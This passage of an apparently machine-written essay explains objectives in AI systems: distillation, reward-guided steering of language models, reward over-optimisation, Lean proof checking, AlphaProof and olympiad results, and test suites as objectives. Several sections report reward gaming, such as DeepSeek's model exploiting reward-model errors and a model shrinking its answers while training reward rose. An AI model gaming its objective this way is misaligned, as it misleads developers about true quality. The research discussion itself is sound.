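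Sessa and colleagues bring the model's distribution closer to the target by minimising a weighted sum of two measures of mismatch. Forward KL divergence is large when the model neglects answers that best-of-n would often choose, and backward KL divergence is large when the model often gives answers that best-of-n would rarely choose. Using only the backward measure can make a model settle on a few safe answers. Miłosz and colleagues saw something similar in chess when they used each measure to keep their network close to the original. The typical probability of playing a complete five-move mate fell from 0.161 to 0.126 with the backward measure and rose slightly with the forward measure.

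BOND works in rounds and updates its reference model as training proceeds, so each round of selection starts from a better model, as in AlphaGo Zero. In the ideal case, a model that perfectly copied its own best-of-4, and then the best-of-4 of the result, would match the best-of-16 of the original. Sessa and colleagues report that, on several benchmarks, BOND outperformed other ways of training on a reward model. A later paper, *Faster WIND*, aims to speed up this kind of repeated distillation.

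Distillation can quickly save more compute than it uses. Suppose developers draw 16 answers to each of a million questions, and training uses as much compute as drawing those answers. The whole process then uses as much compute as generating 32 million answers. The distilled model generates one answer to each later question instead of 16, so it makes up for that compute after about 2.1 million questions. A service with a million users who each ask one question a day would reach that number on the third day.

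### Millidge's argument that separate goals are expensive

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has made a general argument from this kind of saving. Millidge observes that agents trained without a world model learn a policy or a value function straight from the reward. They therefore lack the separate world model, goals and planner that people who write about advanced AI often expect in an intelligent system, and that would let someone replace the goals and leave the abilities intact. They are less general as a result, since a policy that is excellent under one reward may be terrible under another.

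Millidge gives several reasons why developers accept the loss. Amortisation reduces the compute needed for each later decision. The agent can also ignore every feature of the world that does not affect its reward, and it can learn shortcuts for situations that keep recurring. He connects this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. Complete separation of goals from abilities is one end of a range of designs, and where developers settle in that range depends on how steep the trade-off is. The argument is about efficiency, so it is consistent with the view that a highly capable system could in principle have almost any goal.

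Jones's exchange rate supports the first reason if an agent makes enough decisions that the compute saved on them exceeds the compute used to train it. Planners can also benefit from ignoring irrelevant features. MuZero, for example, searches with a world model that learns to predict only rewards, values and moves. But a model that has learned only what mattered for the old reward is of little use under a new one, so MuZero gives up some generality for this benefit, as Millidge would expect.

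Chess is a harder case for Millidge's argument. Its objective never changes, so a chess program gains nothing from being able to pursue another. If the computation saved by replacing search with a trained policy always mattered most, the strongest programs would have stopped searching, but they still search, guided by an amortised network. Chess does favour search, because the rules give the program a perfect simulator that takes little compute to run, whereas a robot has to plan with a learned model that may be wrong about pedestrians. Chess engines also play relatively few games, and strength matters more in them than saving compute. Millidge's argument is probably closer to the truth for a robot that makes the same kinds of decision all day, though it supports using less search more strongly than using none.

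### What happens to the score

Once engineers distil the planning robot into a policy, its score becomes a training-time objective, like the reward-trained robot's reward. If they lower the penalty for closeness to people, the distilled robot keeps to the back lanes until they rerun the planner on the recorded situations and retrain the policy on its new choices. Each change also restarts the count towards the break-even point. If a fleet needs five days to reach that point and the engineers adjust the penalty every three, the policy never breaks even with the planner.

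If a player still uses search during a game, its play can be partly changed without retraining. Braun's chess network predicts separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the search scores a position as the probability of a win minus that of a loss. Suppose one move leads to 30% wins, 65% draws and 5% losses, and another to 50%, 18% and 32%. They score 0.25 and 0.18, so the search chooses the first, safer move. If a team that needs a win subtracts 0.2 for a draw, the scores become 0.12 and 0.144, and the search chooses the riskier move. However, the network still predicts probabilities learned from games between players with no penalty for draws. Its move preferences are also unchanged, so they still decide which lines the search explores first, and the network would play as before if used without search.

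Engineers who keep the planner can also check the copy against it by replaying recorded situations and comparing the two systems' choices, but this finds mistakes only in those situations. A small error may bring the distilled robot closer to a crowd than the planner would ever have gone, and the robot would have had no example of the planner's choice there to learn from.

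## Steering a language model with a reward model instead of retraining it

A team with a reward model for a language model's answers can use it as an objective either in training, through reinforcement learning, or at run time, to steer the unchanged language model on every question. With run-time steering, the team can replace the reward model at any time or mix it with others, as a later section describes. Both methods aim for the same distribution of answers, so their results and compute use are easier to compare than those of planners and policies in robotics.

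### The target that both methods share

Suppose the delivery company uses a language model to reply to customers whose parcels are late. The model writes one of three replies, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. To steer the model, multiply each reply's probability by exp(β × reward), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of reply y, r(y) is its reward, Z is the total, and β sets the strength of the steering. The result is called the tilted distribution. With β = 1, the calculation is:

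| Reply | Original probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An apology | 0.6 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| The reason for the delay | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| An apology, the reason and a new delivery time | 0.1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

The products add up to 2.154, and the average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06.

The tilted distribution is the best solution to a particular trade-off, which Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, write as maximising the average reward minus KL(π‖π₀)/β. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the original:

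KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The penalty is zero when the two are identical, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. In the example it is 0.30 nats, so the trade-off has a value of 1.06 − 0.30 = 0.77, calculated from the unrounded figures. Leaving the model alone has a value of 0.5. Always sending the third reply has a value of −0.30, because it would earn a reward of 2 but move the model by 2.30 nats. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained on answers like those the original model writes, so its scores are less reliable for other kinds of answer.

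Reinforcement learning trains the model's weights toward the target. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) describes a common version. The trainer draws several answers to each question, scores them, and makes an answer more likely if it scored higher than the average of the others. The trainer can also subtract a penalty for KL divergence. If training with this penalty worked perfectly, the model would produce the tilted distribution in a single attempt. Some recent training recipes drop the penalty, and the ideal model would then always send the third reply.

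Z is the obstacle at run time because computing it requires scoring every answer the model could write. Run-time methods therefore approximate the target from a limited number of samples.

### Approximating the target at run time

Best-of-n is the simplest approximation. With n = 4, all four draws miss the third reply with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so the company sends it 34% of the time, the bare apology 13% (0.6⁴) and the reason alone 53%. The KL divergence is 0.52 nats and the average reward is 1.21, close to the 1.26 that a tilted distribution with the same divergence would average.

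*Best-of-n* also has a limit on how far it can move a model, whatever the reward model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. The example stays below the limit because several of the four draws are often the same reply. For long answers, where repeats are rare, the limit is nearly exact. The computation grows in proportion to n but the divergence only with its logarithm, so moving a model by 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers per question.

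A variant called soft best-of-n also draws n answers, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). Its distribution approaches the tilted distribution as n grows. Geuter and colleagues quote a bound that limits the remaining divergence in the example to 0.18 nats for n = 4 and 0.05 nats for n = 16.

Token-level guidance steers the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the first and third replies both begin with "Sorry" and the second begins with "Roadworks". The original model starts with "Sorry" 70% of the time. The correct multiplier for a first word is the average of exp(reward) over everything that might follow it, which is 1.91 for "Sorry" and 2.72 for "Roadworks". These multipliers give "Sorry" a 62% chance, which equals the combined share of its two replies in the tilted distribution. If the company used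 the exponential of the average reward instead, "Sorry" would get only 53%, because averaging the rewards first gives too little weight to the small chance of an excellent ending.

A token-level method therefore has to estimate how unfinished text will turn out. Controlled decoding trains a separate scorer for unfinished answers. ARGS scores them with an ordinary reward model, even though that model was trained on complete answers. GenARM trains a reward model that scores each possible next token directly. A team that changes the reward has to retrain the scorers in controlled decoding and GenARM, just as it would have to retrain the value estimate at the end of a robot's plan.

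Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, avoid training a scorer by using a form of model predictive control. Their method adds random numbers to the vector from which the language model computes each next token, generates a batch of complete answers and scores them. It then refines the random numbers over several rounds, much as TD-MPC2's planner refines its action sequences. They report higher rewards than best-of-n for the same number of answers. However, the rounds must run one after another, whereas best-of-n can generate all its answers at once.

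### What steering costs

Run-time steering adds to the computation per answer, the memory needed to hold the reward model and often the time a user waits. Geuter and colleagues tried to reduce the waiting time for mathematics and science questions, which their models solved one reasoning step at a time. A small model proposes n versions of the next step, and a step-level reward model scores them from 0 to 1. The method adjusts each score according to how probable the step is under the large model:

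adjusted reward = r + (1/β) log(probability under the large model / probability under the small model)

With β = 20, the value used in the experiments, a step that is ten times more probable under the large model gains 0.115 in adjusted reward. The method picks one step by soft best-of-n. If that step's adjusted reward is below 0.5, the large model writes n new versions and the method picks from those instead.

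The largest time saving was 28%, with a small model of 1.7 billion weights, a large one of 14 billion and n = 4. Multiplying the reported time per step by the number of steps gives about 15 seconds per problem, compared with 21 seconds for soft best-of-4 with the large model alone. The same calculation gives savings of 17% to 26% in the other three settings. With the same two models and n = 16, accuracy fell by about 3% in relative terms.

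The 28% saving is relative to a method that generates four versions of every step, not to asking the large model once. The system also needs three models, each on its own graphics processor in these tests. Including the reward model's 7 billion weights, it holds 22.7 billion weights in memory, 62% more than the large model alone.

Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, measured how much more computation frequent steering takes in diffusion language models, which start with a fully blanked-out answer and fill in the words in any order. Sequential guidance recalculates both the language model's probabilities and the reward model's influence on them after every token. FastGuide calculates the reward model's influence once for a group of up to eight tokens and updates only the language model's probabilities in between.

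The results for a diffusion model called Dream-7B on one benchmark were typical. Thaker and colleagues generated four answers per prompt with each method and reported the highest reward. A separate language model also rated quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | Reward-model score | Separate judge | Seconds per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, no guidance | 4.41 | 4.06 | 6.3 |
| Sequential guidance | 5.42 | 4.15 | 22.9 |
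| FastGuide | 4.70 | 4.04 | 6.2 |

Across three benchmarks and two models, sequential guidance gained 0.6 to 1.0 reward points over best-of-4 but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. FastGuide gained 0.1 to 0.65 points over best-of-4 and took 0.9 to 1.3 times as long.

The methods differed much less in the separate judge's ratings. Sequential guidance scored only 0.03 to 0.09 points above best-of-4, and FastGuide scored between 0.02 below and 0.05 above it. Most of the improvement in the reward model's score therefore did not carry over to the judge's ratings. A company choosing between these methods would have little reason to pay for more than best-of-4.

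### Step-level search against trained reasoning

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish outcome-level rewards, which score a finished answer, from step-level rewards, which score each stage of the reasoning. Step-level rewards make tree search possible because the system can drop a poor line of reasoning before finishing it.

The potential gain from judging each step is large. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently. A single attempt succeeds 11% of the time. Four complete attempts with a perfect check of the final answer raise this to 37%. Four attempts at each step, with a perfect judge of steps, raise it to 98% for the same amount of generated text. But if the judge lets a wrong step through at one step in ten, the success rate drops to 35%, slightly below the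 37% from four complete attempts.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its January 2025 report on the model lists step-level reward models and tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek struggled to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The language model also learned to exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model took additional computing resources. Tree search had worked in Go, but a language model can continue a text in far more ways than a player can continue a game, and DeepSeek could not train a value model good enough to guide the search.

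The successful method was reinforcement learning with simple rules that checked the final answer. DeepSeek-R1 learned to write long solutions in which it tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again. This gives the model some of the benefits of a tree search within a single answer, without a reward model at run time. Developers can use these rules in training because they know the correct answers to the training problems, but nobody knows the answer to a new question in advance. Formal proofs are an exception, because software can check them exactly.

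Mittal and colleagues compared reinforcement learning of this kind with two run-time methods on models of 3 to 4 billion weights. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step. Power sampling, which is much slower, samples more often from answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Neither method uses a reward, so the experiment tests how far search can get without an objective from outside the model, and it does not test reward-guided decoding.

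On easier problems, two methods of steering a model at run time, power sampling and beam search, competed well with retraining it by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B solved 58.3% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 66.9%, power sampling at its best setting to 65.8% and beam search to 69.2%. On a second set, power sampling did best, with 30.7% against 27.2% for reinforcement learning. But on harder competition problems, with a stronger model, both run-time methods did worse than ordinary sampling, while reinforcement learning did best.

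The delivery company's replies show why. If power sampling squares each probability before rescaling, the probability of the bare apology rises from 60% to 78%, although it is the worst reply. Searching for probable answers helps when the model's most probable answer is right, but on hard problems that answer is often wrong.

By late 2026, DeepSeek's conclusion about training still seems right. Mittal and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on task rewards as a central part of current training. The case against step-level reward models at run time is weaker. DeepSeek itself reported that they could help rank answers and guide a search, and Geuter and colleagues used one successfully. However, Geuter and colleagues switched off the trained reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, so their results do not show whether step-level search would help a model that has already learned to reason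 at length. Leading developers publish little about how much their products search at run time.

### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements, so it only approximates what people want. As a system is optimised harder against it, true quality rises at first and may then fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. A similar problem occurs when a planner exploits errors in its world model.

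Measuring it directly would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised answers against the proxies and checked the results with the large model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

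best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Here a reflects how quickly true quality improves at first, and b reflects how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy and the method. If a were 1 and b were 0.25 for best-of-n, true reward would peak at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to about 150 answers per question. With 60,000 answers it would fall to 0.66, although the proxy's score would still be rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

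Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If half the variation in its scores were normally distributed noise, half of each apparent gain would be real, so true quality would still rise.

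Both methods over-optimised. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL divergence for the same effect, so the two curves cannot be compared directly at equal d. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's true reward, but its true reward peaked higher. Penalising KL divergence during training had about the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

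Training without a separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Mittal and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they used reinforcement learning to make a model's answers as probable as possible under the original model. Each additional token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so the model learned to write shorter and shorter answers. Accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems was 63.5% when they stopped training early and 19.6% at the end, though the training reward had kept improving. Beam search has the same objective but optimises it too weakly to reach this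 extreme.

The amount of human feedback limits how much optimisation is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat each answer's true quality as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the model further cannot raise the limit. Because the divergence of best-of-n grows with log n, the useful number of answers can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

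Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-weight model in place of human judges. They used reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, both for best-of-n and for a close approximation of the tilted distribution. For the smallest reward model, however, they could not tell from the data whether the peak grew with √(log M) or log M. If it is proportional to √(log M), increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by only about 11%. They did not test reinforcement learning itself.

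The delivery company can correct over-optimisation more easily if it steers the model at run time. If replies become long and padded, staff can rate sample replies at several values of n and reduce n the same day. If the company had used reinforcement learning instead, it would have to return to an earlier saved version of the model or train it again.

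## Formal proof checkers and tests as the objective in mathematics and code

The best checker in mathematics is the proof assistant, a program that can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Unlike a reward model, it almost never accepts a bad proof. Most recent AI work on proofs uses a proof assistant called Lean.

### What a proof checker checks

In Lean, a theorem is a statement in a precise programming language, and a proof is an object that the software can check against that statement. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The proof is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order.

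People rarely write these functions by hand. They write tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify this" or "split this into two cases", and Lean builds the function from them. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that the result proves the statement. Because the kernel rejects invalid proofs, nobody has to trust the tactics or whatever wrote them, even if it was a neural network that often suggests nonsense.

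A proof checker's kernel is an unusually strong explicit objective. It accepts or rejects each proof without noise, and checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. Anyone who knows the formal language can read the statement and see what the system is trying to prove.

Exact checking matters most on hard problems. If a system writes 500 independent attempts at a proof and each has a 1% chance of being right, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is right, and the kernel will pick it out. With a grader that accepts one wrong proof in 1,000 instead of the kernel, about 9% of the accepted proofs will be wrong. If only one attempt in 10,000 is right, about 91% of the proofs that grader accepts will be wrong.

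The guarantee has conditions. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step and add axioms, which it accepts without proof. Engineers have to close both loopholes before they use Lean's checks to train a system. Someone also has to translate the problem into Lean, and a mistake there results in a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits one prover, AlphaProof, with completely eliminating hallucinations. That is fair for its proofs, but the statements it receives can still be mistranslated.

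### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's adaptation of AlphaZero to Lean. Hubert and colleagues describe four stages.

AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning, which needs a huge number of practice problems, but people have written relatively few in the formal language Lean. A version of the language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million formal statements. A translation that changed a problem's meaning did no harm in practice, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever statement came out. In a problem that somebody wanted solved, the same error would leave the system working on the wrong statement.

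Next, a network with 3 billion weights takes the state of the proof, meaning what is known and what remains to be shown, and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how many steps are left. A tree search like AlphaZero's then tries the tactics in Lean.

Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, but only the longest part counts towards the score. Including the splitting step, a split into parts of three and five steps scores −6, while a split into two parts of four steps scores −5. Both proofs have nine steps in total, so the rule favours parts of equal difficulty.

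AlphaProof first trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. In the main phase, it attempted the 80 million statements and learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean verified. This took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not match that even with far more search, so training had replaced search, as it did for Jones in Hex.

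In the last stage, used for the hardest problems, AlphaProof adapts to a single problem by generating variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and training further on them. The kernel then serves as a training objective while the system is in use.

Hubert and colleagues measured performance at different amounts of computation on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school students, and from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates.

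| Compute per problem | IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days with adaptation | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days with adaptation | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier prover in the comparison solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. But the setting in the last row uses 360,000 times as much compute as the one in the first and solves only about twice as many problems. At 500 TPU-days each, 160 problems would use as much compute as the whole main training phase. With full adaptation, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the olympiad problems in number theory and algebra, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

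At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, after two to three days of adaptation for each. People had translated the problem statements into Lean by hand. Several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

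### Formal and ordinary-language proofs at the olympiad

A year later, models that wrote proofs in ordinary language had overtaken that score.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Time | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 2–3 days for each AlphaProof problem | Lean, for AlphaProof's proofs |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former IMO medallists |
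| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots.note-3.0 | 42 each | A fixed deadline after the contest | The IMO's official process |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | Not reported | Agents based on Claude |

OpenAI's 2025 model used no tools and no formal language. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's researchers as crediting general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at run time. A month before the contest, the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that anyone could train a model this way because "you can't hire enough humans to grade" so many long proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Lean solves this problem directly. OpenAI evidently found another way around it but has not explained how.

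DeepMind, which had built the strongest formal prover a year earlier, changed its approach too. It won gold in 2025 with a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, which also scored 35. According to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the company gave the model extra thinking time, good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints.

The formal provers also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Harmonic's Aristotle as reaching gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. On the 2025 Putnam, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of 12 problems, and AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. These systems are hybrids to varying degrees. Aristotle combines a tree search over Lean proofs with a component that reasons informally, and Seed-Prover is a language model trained to call tools.

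Of the six models' 2026 scores, only Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's were officially graded, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026). An investor at Menlo Ventures tested the other four models and used AI agents as graders. Those four scores are weaker evidence, because an AI grader is another learned judge that can accept a bad proof. Still, Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks under official grading, as did only seven of the 666 students.

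Contest scores therefore no longer show an advantage for writing proofs in Lean. It is harder to say whether formal proof takes more compute. DeepMind published the compute AlphaProof used, but OpenAI did not do the same for its 2025 model, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes that neither Chinese company released enough detail to compare computing resources.

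### Research problems, where nobody has the answers

A proof checker is more useful on open problems, because they have no answer key and few people can judge a proof. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

OpenAI has found arguments in ordinary language first and translated them into Lean afterwards. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results from August 2026 for which the model produced the arguments and people helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000.

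In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions and carries a million-dollar prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the argument and another 17 to formalise and verify it, which added only about 19% to the working time.

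On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and more to follow. It warns in the accompanying documentation that some of the unformalised results could contain issues, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

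OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722 (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, Retraction Watch, 2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two depended on it. The kernel of a formal proof checker rejects any proof that rests on such an error.

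Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to be right or fixable, but worries about the majority that lack a Lean proof. The model can now produce results faster than anyone, including OpenAI, has formalised them.

When Lean accepts a formal proof, the written proof it was translated from may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the school algebra claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while the original gives 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write that argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the correct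 factors. Lean accepted this proof, so the check did not reveal the error in the written one.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one step, the paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code proves a weaker bound that needs five. In another, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They argue that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper is right, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

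This follows from the objective, because the kernel checks whether a theorem is true but cannot reward a clear explanation. Mathematicians want both. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October manuscripts as AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A lab that optimised only for passing Lean's check would have no reason to make its manuscripts easier to read.

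### Specifications and tests for programs

Proof assistants can check programs as well as theorems. Suppose the delivery company wants a program that puts the robot's parcels in order of deadline. A test suite is a list of examples, such as "given parcels due at 3, 1 and 2 o'clock, return 1, 2, 3". A program that stored the right output for each example would pass every test and fail on any other list. A formal specification requires that, for every possible list of parcels, the output is in order of deadline and contains exactly the same parcels.

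The second half of that specification is easy to forget. Without it, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification, because an empty list is in order. Lean would accept a proof that it does, and the robot would deliver nothing. An exact checker makes a weak specification more dangerous in one respect, because the faulty program now comes with a formal proof that it satisfies the specification.

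Verified programs such as CompCert, a compiler for C, already exist, but Hubert and colleagues note that such projects usually take a great deal of expert work. Language models have started to reduce that work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, which probably explains part of the gap, though the sets of problems also differed.

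*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing code, specifications and proofs separately in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct code 61.4% of the time, a sound and complete specification 51.0% of the time and a successful proof 3.6% of the time. Proof-writing was the weakest of the three, but the Putnam results suggest that newer models are much better at it. The specification figure is more worrying, because if a model gets its own specification wrong half the time, even a perfect prover will often prove the wrong thing.

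Most software has no formal specification, so tests serve as the objective. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model edits the code and succeeds if the result passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

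A test can reject a correct solution if, for example, it requires an exact error message that the task didn't specify. Used for evaluation, such a test makes good models look worse than they are. It is more harmful as a training objective, because it penalises correct work and rewards guessing the test-writer's habits. A model that has already seen the official solution will pass such a test more easily than one that solves the problem from scratch.

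### What a specification costs

A checker is most useful when the specification is short and the solution is long. The statement of a famous conjecture may fit on one line and need a thousand lines of proof, and mathematicians will never change the statement. Most commercial software needs a long specification. A full specification of a company's customer app would be about as long as the app, and nobody could fully specify a courteous reply to an angry customer.

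Verification is also less worthwhile when the specification changes often. Suppose that a careful specification of the parcel-ordering program takes 40 hours to write and saves two hours of review on each new version. After 20 versions, it has saved as much time as it took to write. If the company changes its rules every ten versions and has to start again each time, it never recovers that time. Verification is more likely to be worthwhile for a compiler or an encryption library, because the rules are stable and errors have serious consequences.

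Using a checker as a training signal avoids most of these drawbacks. The developer writes each specification once, or generates millions as DeepMind did, and the customer never has to see them. A lab that trained only on human judgements would have to pay for far more grading. Developers therefore probably need automatic checks to train a competitive mathematics or coding model, even though the finished model can work without them.

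At run time the advantage is narrower. A customer who needs only a probable answer can get one from a language model without a Lean proof, as the official olympiad graders effectively did. The checker can provide certainty, and using it took about a fifth more time in the Navier–Stokes case. But the customer first has to state in Lean what they want, and a person still has to read the statement and confirm that it is the right one.

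## Planners trained end to end around a reward module

Nobody has an exact formula for how a delivery robot should move through a crowd, but engineers who want a run-time objective for such a task can learn one through training. They build the planning procedure into the network, place a learned reward module in front of it and train everything on the quality of the final behaviour. If the robot moves badly, the correction passes back through the planning steps into the reward module.

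### Planning as layers of a network

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built this design around value iteration, a standard way to work out the value of every state. On a map divided into squares, the method repeats two steps:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next square)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in square s, and γ is again the discount factor.

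Suppose a robot stands in the bottom middle square of a grid with two rows and three columns. The top right square is the customer's doorstep and has a reward of 1. A person occupies the top middle square, which has a reward of −1. The other squares have a reward of 0. The robot can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right, every move succeeds, and γ is 0.9. All values start at 0, so after one round each square's value equals its reward.

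| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row after round 1 | 0 | −1 (person) | 1 (doorstep) |
| Bottom row after round 1 | 0 | 0 (robot) | 0 |
| Top row after round 2 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Bottom row after round 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

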